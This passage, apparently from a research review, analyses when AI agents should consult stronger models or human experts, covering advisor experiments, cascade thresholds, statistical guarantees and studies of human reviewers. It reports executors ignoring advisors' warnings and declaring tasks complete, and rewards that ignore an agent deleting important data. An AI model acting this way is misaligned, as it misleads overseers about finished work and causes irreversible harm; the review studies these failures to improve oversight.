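The reward also leaves out damage. A run that passes the automatic tests earns the same reward whether or not the agent deleted something important along the way. A policy trained this way learns to ask for advice where it raises the pass rate, which may not be where a mistake would be irreversible. A check before delivery is useful for a bug fix because the agent can still revise the code, but it comes too late for an agent that has already emailed a customer or erased a database. Coding assistants usually handle such actions with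 separate permission requests. None of the other experiments with advisors discussed here counts irreversible damage either, so operators can't use the results to decide which actions need a person's approval.

### Advice that the executor ignores

The executor often ignored advice even when it was better timed. Sowietzki and colleagues had a model sort the failed runs by main cause, and it attributed 58% of ARIA's remaining failures on SWE-bench (roughly 45 of its 150 runs) to ignored advice. The researchers also read a sample of runs themselves and found cases in which the advisor had flagged the work as off track in its final review. In each case, the executor received the advice but made no correction and declared the task complete.

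The 58% figure is uncertain because the judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same model that gave the advice, and it might attribute too many failures to the executor not following that advice. People agreed with its choice of main cause in seven of the ten ARIA runs they checked. Following the advice also wouldn't have made every run counted in the 58% succeed, since ARIA would then have solved about 78% of the tasks, well above the 62% that the advisor's model solved alone.

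A model may be more likely to use advice that it requested. On SWE-bench, ignored advice was the main cause of 71% of failures when the system asked for advice at every decision point, up to ten times, and 16% when the timing was random. It was the main cause of no failures when the orchestrating model chose when to consult. This comparison is weak evidence, however, because the orchestrating model made so few requests that it had little advice to ignore.

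*Collective Reasoning, Single-Writer Execution* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a system where specialist models review the executor's work on Terminal-Bench. The executor changed or replaced its planned next action in 3 of the 12 cases where the reviews departed from its plan, and in 30 of the 75 where they confirmed it. Disagreement did not visibly make the executor more likely to change course, although 12 cases are very few. The executor did follow some advice. After a database lookup failed, a specialist suggested printing the raw response. The executor did this, found the error in its query and retrieved the data it needed.

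An executor is sometimes right to reject advice. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, Claude generally follows the advisor but points out the conflict if a recommended step fails or the files contradict a claim. An unresolved conflict of this kind would be a natural reason to call a person, and the system would not need a confidence score to do so because the stronger model has already given a warning. ARIA instead allows one more round of revision and then delivers the result.

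Such a rule may be hard to build with the current commercial tool. When Opus 5 is the advisor, Anthropic returns the advice encrypted. The executor can use it, but the developer can't read it or directly check whether the executor followed it. A developer who wants to audit how the advice is used has to choose an older advisor, such as Opus 4.8, which returns readable advice.

### Learning which advisors to trust

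An executor that follows all advice will also follow bad advice. *BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026) describes a memory that tracks how reliable each advisor is on different kinds of question, and how well the executor does alone. The memory updates these estimates whenever the correct answer to a question becomes known. When the executor consults its advisors, the system adjusts the executor's attention so that answers from less reliable advisors have less influence.

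The system also decides whether to use advice at all. Let T be the estimated chance that the most reliable advisor is right, a the model's accuracy alone, r its accuracy when it has reliable advice and d the accuracy it loses when the advice is unreliable. Then

gain from consulting = T(r − a) − (1 − T)d.

Suppose a model is right 66% of the time alone and 80% of the time with reliable advice, and bad advice lowers its accuracy by 20 percentage points. Consulting then improves its accuracy on average if more than 59% of the advice is reliable. If the model alone were right 75% of the time, more than 80% of the advice would have to be reliable, because good advice would add only 5 points instead of 14.

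To test this, Feng and colleagues gave six advisors' answers to Qwen3-14B, an open model, and replaced a growing share of them with fluent but wrong ones. These results are for the harder of their two groups of benchmarks:

| Share of advice replaced | Model alone | Reads all the advice | With the memory | Questions on which the memory chose to consult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.5% | 69.8% | 76.1% | 90% |
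| 50% | 66.5% | 60.4% | 71.6% | 76% |
| 100% | 66.5% | 50.6% | 68.6% | 21% |

Bad advice made the model less accurate than it was unaided, unless it had the memory. The memory kept its accuracy above the unaided level because the model largely stopped consulting. It needed few checked answers to learn this, and the gains were clear when the researchers checked fewer than 1% of the questions, or about 170.

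These were mostly single questions with known answers. The method also needs access to the model's internal workings, which commercial interfaces don't usually provide. Bad advisors were fairly easy to recognize in the test, because an advisor that is nearly always wrong soon gets a poor record. An advisor that is usually right but shares the executor's mistakes is harder to spot, because its record is good. The memory's estimates were also too high for the worst advisors, at about a 20% chance of being right when almost all advice was wrong.

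### Handing over before the answer is finished

A system can avoid the problem of ignored advice by handing the whole case to the stronger model as soon as trouble appears. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) studies a cheap model that can hand over a case partway through an answer. As the model writes, a separate calculation keeps updating p, the estimated probability that the finished answer will be right, using signals such as how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The calculation is trained on earlier answers already known to be right or wrong.

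The simplest stopping rule compares escalating now with finishing the answer. Using the same symbols as the threshold formula in the theory section, the system should escalate when

p < h − c/L + (cost of finishing the answer)/L.

The last term, which is new, accounts for the work saved by stopping the cheap model early. This saving makes escalation more attractive at the start of an answer and shrinks to zero as the answer nears its end.

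But the simple rule ignores that the next few tokens may show whether the model is on the right track, and that little is lost by waiting for them. The value of waiting lowers the best threshold early on, and it too disappears at the end, when no more evidence can arrive. Whether the threshold rises or falls over time depends on which effect is stronger. Shaikh proves that if the signals are independent given the outcome, the best policy has a threshold at each step, and finds the thresholds by working backward from the last step.

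In a simulation with 40 steps, the strong model was right 90% of the time. Each escalation counted as 0.15 of an error, and each step of the cheap model counted as 0.002. The simple rule's threshold fell from 0.828 to 0.75. The best policy's threshold stayed between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last step, when it rose to 0.75. The simple rule escalated 68% of cases, many of them at the first token, and reached 93.4% accuracy, while the best policy escalated 40% and reached 96.0%. Both accuracies are too high because the simulated strong model did equally well on easy and hard cases.

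Confident errors also lowered accuracy in the simulation. When Shaikh made 30% of the cheap model's errors look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The escalation rate also fell, from 47% to 37%, so an operator watching only that rate would have thought the system was improving.

Shaikh then tested the idea on 257 short Python problems, using Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model solved 62.3% and the larger one 80.9%. The larger model solved 54 of the smaller model's 97 failures, so even perfect escalation could have reached only 83.3%. The estimate of p was close to chance at the start of an answer, with an AUROC of 0.51, and improved to 0.76 by the end, so a system that stops early has to act on weaker evidence.

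Stopping the small model early still saved tokens. With a threshold of 0.5, the system escalated 37% of the problems, on average 29% of the way through the small model's answer, and solved 74.7% of all problems. It generated slightly fewer tokens in total than the small model working alone. Waiting for complete answers before escalating solved 75.0% but took 41% more tokens than the small model alone. Token counts understate the cost of escalation because a token from the large model costs more to produce. Shaikh also tuned both methods on the problems used to compare them.

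This test used one fixed threshold, so it did not check whether the changing threshold works with real models. The answers also averaged only about 60 tokens. In a long agent task, the stronger model would have to continue from half-edited files and earlier actions, some of which it might not be able to undo.

### Searching before asking a person

A stronger model can't help when the missing information is something only the user knows, such as the latest acceptable delivery date. The agent can look through old orders and emails, or ask the user. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this choice for several agents that share one person. In each period, an agent can search, do work that doesn't depend on the missing fact, or wait, and it can submit its question at any point. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question per period. An agent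 that finds the answer before the person replies can withdraw its question.

Suppose an agent has asked and has no other work to do. While the person is unavailable, another search is worthwhile if

chance of success × (cost of an answer + expected cost of waiting) > cost of a search.

If an answer costs $1 of the person's time, each period of delay costs $1, and the person is available half the time, a successful search saves $3. A $0.10 search is therefore worthwhile if its chance of success is above 3.3%. If there is a 60% chance that the records contain the fact, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it when they do, the chance of success falls from 30% on the first search to 4.3% on the fifth and 2.2% on the sixth. The agent should therefore stop searching after five failures.

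The best time to submit the question depends on the cost of the interruption. In the same example, if an interruption costs $1.50 or less, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits. If an interruption costs $8, the agent should search three times before asking.

An agent with other useful work should sometimes ask sooner, because it can do that work while it waits. In one example from Wang and colleagues, an agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if the search fails. If it has one period of other work, it should ask immediately, and the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75%. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses people's time.

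When several agents put questions to the same person, each question delays the others. Wang and colleagues designed a policy that estimates these delays for every pair of tasks. On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its cost was on average within 0.07% of the best possible. Its cost was 18% lower than always asking about the most urgent task first, 31% lower than asking in random order and 29% lower than searching once and then asking.

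They also tested the policy with agents running GPT-6.1 Sol. Each agent had to choose the cheapest supplier that met an unstated delivery deadline, and four agents shared one person. The costs are in units of one period's delay to one task:

| Person available | Cost of a search | Saving over always asking | Saving over searching once, then asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 5.8% | 34.8% |
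| Always | 1.5 | 0% | 45.6% |
| 25% of the time | 0.1 | 27.2% | 23.8% |
| 25% of the time | 1.5 | 11.2% | 13.9% |

If the person is always available and searching takes a lot of resources, agents should ask without searching first. Searching first is most useful when it takes few resources and the person is busy. The exact savings are uncertain because each row averages only ten sets of tasks, and the results varied widely with when the person happened to be available.

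The "person" in this experiment was a script that always gave the right answer. The agents made no mistakes either, recognizing the deadline in all 91 sets of documents that contained it and rejecting all 276 that didn't. The savings therefore measure only time and effort. In real records, an agent might find an outdated deadline, withdraw its question and order from the wrong supplier. The person would never see the case, and the withdrawn question would count as a saving.

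## Simulated three-tier systems with a human expert at the top

Like the supplier experiment, simulations of complete three-tier systems replace the person with a stand-in that always gives the right answer. Researchers run a cheap model and a strong one on a dataset, and when neither passes its tests, the program uses the dataset's correct answer as the expert's. Researchers can then try many thresholds on thousands of questions cheaply, but the results depend heavily on the price they assign to the expert.

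### Two tests from one score

Fanconi and van der Schaar's system uses confidence to decide whether to call the large model and uncertainty to decide whether to call the expert. It calculates both by fitting a Bayesian logistic regression to the same 100 calibration questions, which gives a range of plausible curves linking the raw YES-or-NO score to the probability that an answer is right. An answer's confidence is the average of the probabilities from those curves, and its uncertainty is their standard deviation. For example, if the curves give probabilities of around 0.72, 0.75 and 0.78, the confidence is 0.75 and the uncertainty is about 0.03.

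The uncertainty therefore mostly measures how well 100 examples pin down the curve, not how hard the question is. Two answers with the same raw score always get the same confidence and the same uncertainty, so the second test adds no information about the question. The uncertainty also shrinks as the calibration set grows. If a model is right 60% of the time, an estimate of that rate from 100 examples has a standard deviation of about 0.05, which is also where Fanconi and van der Schaar start their uncertainty thresholds. With 10,000 examples it would be about 0.005, and hardly any questions would reach the expert at the same threshold, although the model would be no more accurate.

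The design fails most clearly when a model's confidence in its answer and its uncertainty are both low. Suppose the large model's answer has a confidence of 0.30 and an uncertainty of 0.02. The system checks only the uncertainty at this stage, so the user receives an answer with a 70% chance of being wrong. A minimum confidence for the large model would fix this.

### The price of asking the expert

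The system adjusts its thresholds to minimize

risk = share of wrong answers accepted + λc × average computing cost + λa × share of abstentions.

Fanconi and van der Schaar set λa, the penalty for an abstention, at 0.1, so ten questions to the expert count as much as one error. With a perfect expert, the ideal rule is to ask whenever the chance of error exceeds 10%. This is the threshold formula from the theory section with h = 1 and c/L = 0.1. If a review costs $5, the setting implies that an error costs $50. The system can only approximate this rule because it calls the expert based on uncertainty rather than the chance of error.

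The penalty for computing is harder to defend. A call's penalty in units is the model's size in billions of parameters, multiplied by the sum of the tokens read and five times the tokens written. Each unit counts as 0.00001 of an error. If a large model with 8 billion parameters reads a 250-token question and writes a 200-token answer, the penalty is 8 × (250 + 5 × 200) = 10,000 units, or 0.1 of an error. Asking the expert carries the same penalty, and the expert is never wrong, so at these lengths there would be no reason to call the large model about a doubtful question. In the dollar example at the start, however, a human review cost 167 times as much as a call to the strong model, so the simulation can't show how often a real system should ask a person.

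### Gains on school science, almost none on medicine

Fanconi and van der Schaar first tested the step from the small model to the large one, without an expert. They used an easier and a harder set of school science questions, and questions from US and Indian medical exams. For each pair of models, they measured how much accuracy the cascade gained per unit of extra cost, compared with sending every question to the large model. If the large model alone adds 2 points of accuracy per unit, a cascade that scores +118% on this measure adds about 4.4.

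These are the results when the large model checks the small model's answer with a single YES or NO, with standard errors:

| Models (billions of parameters) | Easier science | Harder science | US medical exam | Indian medical exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 and 8 | +118% ± 16 | +38% ± 14 | −7% ± 10 | −4% ± 9 |
| Qwen, 1.5 and 7 | +243% ± 36 | +89% ± 26 | +2% ± 16 | −10% ± 10 |
| Llama, 3 and 8 | +77% ± 112 | −1% ± 84 | −34% ± 46 | −39% ± 20 |
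| Qwen, 3 and 7 | +314% ± 136 | +99% ± 76 | −24% ± 17 | −17% ± 17 |

The gains on science questions are clear for the two pairs with the smallest first models. When the two models are closer in size, the estimates are too noisy to conclude much from. No pair shows a clear gain on either medical exam. (The workshop paper gives the first US exam figure as +5.6% in one place and −6.6% in another, but neither differs from zero by more than its standard error.) When the 1-billion-parameter Llama checked its own answers in the same way, it gained nothing on any of the four sets.

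The most likely reason for the medical result is that the score hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. Escalation would then be close to random, and the checking would be wasted. If the 8-billion-parameter model reads the question and answer from the earlier example and writes one token, the check takes about 3,640 units, more than a third of what its own answer would take.

The test may also understate how useful the score could be. The program escalated questions at random, with a probability set by the score, whereas a threshold would always escalate the most doubtful ones first. This may explain why, on the Indian exam, the first Llama pair gained 30% ± 12 with raw scores but nothing after calibration. Calibration can pull most scores toward the same middle value, which makes random escalation less selective. All of these models are also far weaker than current ones, so the failure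 on medical questions may not carry over to current models.

### Learning from the cases that reach the expert

In a second experiment, Fanconi and van der Schaar added the expert and let the system adjust its thresholds from the expert's answers, in batches of ten. On both science sets and the Indian exam, the cascade accumulated less risk over 1,000 questions than either model working alone with the same access to the expert. On the US exam the advantage was less clear. The risk measure combines errors, computing and abstentions, so it doesn't show how often the system asked the expert or how many of the accepted answers were wrong.

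The formula for learning also has a problem, at least as the workshop paper prints it. It starts from 1 and subtracts only the models' right answers, so every question the expert answers counts as a full error. With the abstention penalty added, asking the expert counts as 1.1 errors, while a wrong answer counts as 1. A system that minimized this formula would learn never to ask the expert. It is unclear whether the experiments used the formula in this form.

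Even with the correct formula, learning can stop, because the system receives right answers only for questions on which it abstains. If the thresholds drift until no questions reach the expert, the system receives no more answers it could use to correct them.

Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues study this problem in theory in *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*. Their agent sorts queries into classes and learns the correct class only when it pays an expert. Each query is a point in d-dimensional space. For each class, the agent tracks the region enclosed by the expert-labelled points. It answers alone when a new query falls inside one of these regions and asks the expert otherwise. The agent can safely rely on an enclosed region only if the true class has no holes or dents.

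This method is meant for cases in which the number of queries is at least exponential in d, the number of dimensions. Numerical representations of text usually have hundreds of dimensions, and 2^100 is already about 10^30 queries. The bound from Plaut and colleagues on asking a mentor worsened with the number of dimensions in much the same way. A practical system has to guess how far an expert's answer applies to similar questions, and it can check those guesses only by sending the expert some cases that it would otherwise accept.

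### Sending a case past the strong model

In early abstention, the cheap model sends a case straight to the expert, which saves a call to the strong model when that model would have abstained anyway. Zellinger and colleagues first checked whether cheap models can predict when strong models will abstain. In their illustration, the strong model abstains on 30% of queries. The cheap model flags a fifth of those, or 6% of all queries, and wrongly flags another 1.5% that the strong model would have answered. The system therefore skips the strong model on 7.5% of queries and saves about nine tenths of the cost on each, which gives the 6.75% saving mentioned earlier.

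They then compared cascades with and without early abstention, using 16 pairs of models and a range of penalties for computing and abstention. They set the thresholds on about 300 examples and tested them on about 1,000.

| Benchmark | Errors | Computing cost | Abstention rate | Overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −6.8% | −4.1% | +3.7 points | −1.2% |
| MedMCQA (the Indian medical exam) | −1.6% | −11.1% | +2.2 points | −1.9% |
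| MMLU (exam questions) | −3.2% | −15.2% | +3.0 points | −3.2% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | −1.4% | −7.5% | +2.0 points | +2.0% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −2.4% | −19.7% | +2.5 points | −1.7% |
| XSum (article summaries) | −14.6% | −20.3% | +11.0 points | −7.3% |
| Average | −5.0% | −13.0% | +4.1 points | −2.2% |

The summaries account for much of the average. Without them, errors fall by 3.1% and costs by 11.5%, and abstentions rise by 2.7 points.

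As in the 6.75% example, the extra paid reviews would cost far more than the system saves on computing, about 20 cents per query against less than half a cent. They do prevent some errors, lowering the error rate from 13.7% to 13.0% of queries. That is roughly one error avoided for every six extra abstentions, or about $29 per error. Avoiding an error at that price would be worthwhile if each error cost $100, but an operator could also avoid errors by making the strong model abstain more often. Zellinger and colleagues found that the benefits were concentrated where computing is expensive and abstention is cheap. The opposite holds in a system with people at the top, where each abstention leads to a paid review.

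At these prices, early abstention saves money only if the cheap model is right more than 99.4% of the time when it predicts that the strong model would fail, leaving aside any mistakes in the strong model's answers. In the illustration, it is right 80% of the time. Skipping the strong model saves $0.03 per case, but in one case out of five it causes a $5 review that the strong model would have made unnecessary, which adds an average of $1 per case. Early abstention makes more sense when speed matters, or when the case needs something that no model has, such as a fact only the user knows.

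### Which doubts should go to a person

*Reliable LLM-Based Edge-Cloud-Expert Cascades for Telecom Knowledge Systems* (Hou, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that answers technical questions about telecommunications with a small model on a local device (the edge), a larger one in a data center (the cloud) and a human expert. The system chooses between the cloud model and the expert based on the kind of uncertainty. It measures how much a model's answers change when it rewords the prompt or alters the model's weights. Large changes suggest that the model lacks knowledge of the topic, so the system sends the question to the cloud model, which may know more. If the answers are stable but confidence is low, the question itself may be ambiguous, so the system sends it straight to the expert.

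Fanconi and van der Schaar send these two kinds of question in nearly the opposite directions. They also changed part of their design between the workshop version and the conference version, *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*.

| Cheap model's answer | Fanconi and van der Schaar, workshop | Fanconi and van der Schaar, conference | Hou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
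| Confident, low uncertainty | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Confident, high uncertainty | Expert | Expert | Stronger model |
| Not confident, low uncertainty | Stronger model | Stronger model | Expert |
| Not confident, high uncertainty | Expert | Stronger model | Stronger model |

The change in the last row is an improvement if the strong model is cheap compared with a person, because it may resolve the question before a person is needed. The routing by Hou and colleagues has the clearer rationale, since it is based on what the next tier could add. Their measure of uncertainty also reflects the individual question, though it needs several calls to each model. But low confidence with stable answers doesn't always mean that a question is ambiguous. A clear question may be difficult for the cheap model, and then the system pays for an expert when the cloud model might have been enough.

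### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

An operator who picks the cheapest thresholds that kept the error rate below 5% on a test set may see a higher rate in use, because with enough combinations to choose from, some will look good by luck. Hou and colleagues describe an earlier method, "trust or escalate", in which a judge model either accepts another model's answer or passes it to a person, with a guarantee on agreement with human experts. They provide this type of guarantee for a system with three tiers and two thresholds, one for uncertainty and one for confidence.

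The approach builds on a general method called learn then test, which works as follows:

1. The operator collects questions that experts have answered, drawn from the same source as future questions.
2. Before looking at the results, the operator lists the pairs of thresholds to consider.
3. For each pair, the operator runs the system and counts how often its final answer differs from the expert's.
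4. A statistical test gives the probability of so low a count if the true rate of disagreement were at the limit. The pair passes only if this probability is very small, and the more pairs there are, the smaller it has to be.
5. The operator uses the cheapest pair that passed.

Suppose an operator has 200 expert-answered questions, wants disagreement of at most 5%, and accepts a 10% risk of choosing thresholds that break this limit. A single pair of thresholds chosen in advance passes with up to five disagreements (2.5%). With 100 pairs, the simplest correction divides the 10% risk by 100, so a pair passes only with at most one disagreement. If there is only one threshold to set, the operator can avoid most of this penalty by testing values in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest, and stopping at the first failure. Each value can then have up to five disagreements and still pass.

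The resulting guarantee is that, with at least 90% probability, the system's final answers will differ from the expert's on no more than 5% of all questions. This assumes that the calibration questions and future questions are drawn independently from the same distribution, so the guarantee no longer holds if the distribution shifts.

The guarantee puts no limit on the escalation rate. A system that sends every question to the expert always satisfies it, because every answer is then the expert's own. A model that is wrong on 20% of questions would meet the 5% limit by sending a randomly chosen 75% of them to people. A system can therefore meet the guarantee even with a useless confidence score, and a good score only lets it send fewer questions to people. On TeleQnA, a benchmark of telecommunications questions, Hou and colleagues report lower costs than conventional cascades while meeting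 the required level of reliability.

The 5% is also a share of all questions. If half of them go to the expert, up to 10% of the accepted answers may be wrong, and if 80% do, up to 25%. The operator could get a guarantee about accepted answers alone by applying the same test only to calibration questions that the system accepts, but would then need more expert-answered questions, because the system accepts only some of them.

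### What changes when the expert can be wrong

In all of these simulations, the expert is right by definition. Hou and colleagues judge every answer against the expert's, so their guarantee covers agreement with experts, not correctness. Suppose the guarantee limits disagreement to 5%, 40% of questions reach a person, and real reviewers get 20% of those hard questions wrong. The reviewers' errors would then affect 8% of all questions, and the total error rate could reach 13% without breaking the guarantee.

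Burleigh's study, in which the small models' stated confidence determined which decisions about students' work were escalated, has a similar limit even though it used real human ratings. Those ratings served as the answer key, so a rater's mistake couldn't be counted as an error. The larger Claude model's low agreement with raters on the escalated decisions may be partly due to cases where another rater would also have disagreed.

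By the threshold formula, if the expert is right on only 75% of cases, the best threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.65 at an abstention penalty of 0.1. If the models' confidence is well calibrated and spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, 80% of cases go to the expert at a threshold of 0.90 and 30% at 0.65. An operator who used the simulation's threshold of 0.90 would therefore pay for expert reviews of an extra 50% of cases, on which the models are right 77.5% of the time and the expert 75%. The system would also learn from the expert's mistakes as if they were correct answers. Fanconi and van der Schaar acknowledge that sparse or noisy feedback may hinder learning.

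The simulated expert costs the same and is equally accurate on the first case of the day and the thousandth. Real reviewers have limited time, so a threshold that escalates 80% of cases may leave them less time for each. The threshold also determines which cases they see. A strict threshold sends them many correct answers and a few wrong ones, while a loose one sends mostly wrong answers. The simulations assume the expert is equally accurate under both, but a reviewer who has just approved 50 correct answers in a row may read the next one less carefully.

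## Laboratory studies of people who review what an AI passes on

A simulated expert is equally accurate on every case, but a real reviewer may judge the same case differently depending on what else is in the queue and whether the AI's answer is on the screen. These two influences are easy to confuse because many systems both select the cases and display the AI's answers.

To isolate the effect of the caseload, an experiment can give two groups different cases but the same instructions, and show neither group the AI's answers. To isolate the influence of the AI's answer, it can give everyone the same cases and show the answer to only some people. There is little evidence on dividing work between people and AI. The meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) covers more than 100 experiments, but only three assigned people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance.

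### How pre-filtering changes a caseload

Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases are positive, meaning they contain what the reviewer is looking for. An AI first clears 7,000 cases, including five positives by mistake. The reviewer gets the other 3,000, of which 95 are positive, so prevalence rises from 1% to 3.2%.

A reviewer's *sensitivity* is the share of positive cases they flag, and their *specificity* is the share of negative cases they clear. In this example, sensitivity is always 90%. Specificity is 90% on the full caseload but may be lower on the cases that remain after filtering.

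| | All 10,000 cases | 3,000 cases, specificity still 90% | 3,000 cases, specificity 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 1% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Positives caught | 90 | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| False alarms | 990 | 290.5 | 581 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 8% | 23% | 13% |
| Positives missed by the AI or the reviewer | 10 | 14.5 | 14.5 |

A reviewer's specificity can fall to 80% without the reviewer becoming careless, because the AI clears mostly the easy negatives and leaves the harder ones. For example, a reviewer who would have cleared 94% of the negatives the AI clears and 80% of the rest has an overall specificity of 90%. The AI then removes 70% of the cases but only about 41% of the false alarms.

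Filtering also raises the average number of missed positives from 10 to 14.5, because the reviewer never sees the five that the AI cleared. This assumes that the reviewer would have caught 90% of those five. Filtering adds fewer misses when the reviewer tends to miss the same positives as the AI, because the second check it removes would have caught less. If the reviewer would have missed all five, filtering adds no misses.

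Without such overlap, the reviewer would have to catch 94.7% of the remaining positives to make up for the AI's mistakes. Whether reviewers can do this depends on how they respond when positives become more common.

### Rare targets and shifting standards

People miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. A reviewer might therefore catch a larger share of positives after an AI has removed most of the negatives.

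That gain would probably come with more false alarms. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity made people much less willing to report a target but didn't reliably change their ability to tell targets from other items. Under the standard statistical model of such decisions, if a reviewer raises sensitivity from 90% to 94.7% only by becoming more willing to flag cases, specificity falls from 90% to about 83%. In the example, the reviewer would again catch 90 positives, but with about 500 false alarms instead of 290.

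A rise in prevalence from 1% to 3.2% may also be too small to matter much. The experiments compared rare targets with targets that appeared about half the time, and the average shift in willingness was 1.8 standard deviations. Caruso and colleagues estimate a change of 0.054 standard deviations for each percentage point of prevalence, or about 0.12 for this rise. These figures may be too high, because the smaller studies reported larger effects, a common sign of publication bias.

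The effect could be stronger for extremely rare targets. In data from a baggage-screening game, players spotted 27% of the illegal items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time and 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rarer and more common items were different objects, so some of the gap may come from differences in how hard they were to recognize.

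Rarity can have the opposite effect when people must decide where a category ends. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colors from purple to blue. After 200 dots, blue ones became rarer for some students, who then began to call some purplish dots blue. Later studies found the same shift with threatening faces and unethical research proposals. Neither warning people nor paying them to be consistent prevented it.

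In another of these studies, Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, just as pre-filtering makes positives more common among the cases a reviewer sees. Participants then became less likely to call a given dot blue. By analogy, a content moderator whose queue suddenly contains many serious violations might start to let borderline ones through.

Feedback helps explain why the two lines of research disagree. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) analysed 51 people's judgments of whether dots were blue, made with or without being told after each one if they were right. Partway through, the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%. After the drop, people called fewer dots blue if they got feedback and more if they didn't. The researchers suggest that feedback teaches people that blue dots are rare, while people without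 it notice that they keep answering "no" and may suspect that they are being too strict.

Pre-filtering raises prevalence, so these results would be reversed. Reviewers who learn the right answer immediately should flag more cases, while those who don't may flag fewer, at least where the category has no clear boundary. Many reviewers learn the right answer much later or never. An operator could slip cases with known answers into the queue and reveal each answer immediately. However, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that of seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried for missed rare targets, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms.

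A smaller caseload might also help reviewers stay attentive. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 members of the public and attributed most misses of rare targets to drifting attention. If that holds for reviewers, a shorter queue with a higher proportion of positives could reduce misses even if their standards stayed the same.

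The dot experiments changed how often targets appeared but still included clear non-targets. An AI filter also removes the clearest non-targets, so reviewers lose easy cases to compare with doubtful ones. The experiments don't test how that loss affects reviewers' standards.

### Accuracy on the cases that an AI passes on

In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) ran the cleanest test of a changed caseload. They asked 196 paid participants to sort distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as airplane, bear and boat. For each picture, an AI model estimated how likely it was to choose the right label and how likely a person was, and delegated the picture to a person if the person's chance was higher. One group labelled 20 delegated pictures and knew that the AI had chosen them. A second group also labelled delegated pictures but didn't know about the AI, and a third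 labelled pictures chosen at random.

The two groups with delegated pictures were right 84.5% and 83.7% of the time, compared with 67.1% for the group with random pictures. The second and third groups had the same instructions and saw no AI answers, so the gap of 16.6 percentage points between them comes from the selection of pictures. The AI alone would have been right on only 60% of the delegated pictures. Delegation raised the whole system's accuracy from 75.8% to 80.0%, which implies the AI delegated about 17% of the pictures.

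Hemmer and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to participants' greater belief in their own ability. But they measured that belief after the task, so people may have felt more capable because they had found the pictures easier.

The AI chose these pictures because it predicted that people would do well on them, and they were not the hardest ones. A system that escalates the cases where its model has the lowest confidence may give people a much harder set.

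Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested such a caseload in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. More than 420 paid members of the public answered questions from sources that included graduate-level science exams, long reading passages and conversations in which an AI might be deceptive. Three to five people answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

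| | Test questions from the full set | Test questions on which the AI was least confident |
|---|---|---|
| People without help | 49.9% | 28.4% |
| AI alone | 68.9% | 37.7% |

On the questions the AI was unsure about, the reviewers were much less accurate than on the full set, and less accurate than the AI. Replacing the AI's answers to these questions with theirs would have lowered accuracy by 9 points. An operator who relied on the reviewers' accuracy on the full set would have expected a gain of 12 points.

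People knew some answers that the AI didn't. If the system had always picked the right answer when either had it, accuracy on the uncertain questions would have been 53.3%. But it was hard to tell when the people were right and the AI was wrong. On the full set, the best rule for choosing between the AI's answer and the people's gained only 0.4 points over the AI alone, and the study was far too small to detect such a difference reliably.

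### Telling reviewers why they got a case

When an AI declines a case, the system can tell reviewers that it declined, show them the AI's answer, do both or do neither. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) compared all four options. The AI sorted wildlife photographs from the Serengeti by whether they contained an animal, and declined about 1% of them. The researchers estimated that this would cut the human work for a typical month of photographs from 302 hours to about three.

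The 198 paid participants each judged 80 declined photographs, 20 with each type of message. Across participants, every photograph appeared with every type of message, so differences in accuracy come from the messages and not from the photographs.

| | AI's answer hidden | AI's answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| No message about the AI declining | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Message that the AI declined | 61.9% | about 59% |

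The figures in the right-hand column are calculated from the averages that Bondi and colleagues report. Participants did best when they were told that the AI had declined the photograph but didn't see its answer. The researchers suggest that this message made people expect a hard case and concentrate more, although they didn't measure how long people spent.

In Hemmer and colleagues' experiment, telling people about the delegation made no significant difference. The message had a different meaning in this experiment because it applied to pictures that the AI expected people to handle well. People were also already right about 84% of the time.

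A similar message may have done harm when shown to clinicians. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient could have more than one of these conditions. Every clinician first handled three cases without AI. In the next six, one randomly chosen group saw all of the AI's predictions. For the other group, the system withheld the wrong predictions, along with a few correct ones, and displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician.

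These are the results for conditions on which the AI's prediction was wrong or the system would have withheld it:

| | No AI | AI's prediction shown | Prediction withheld, with a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
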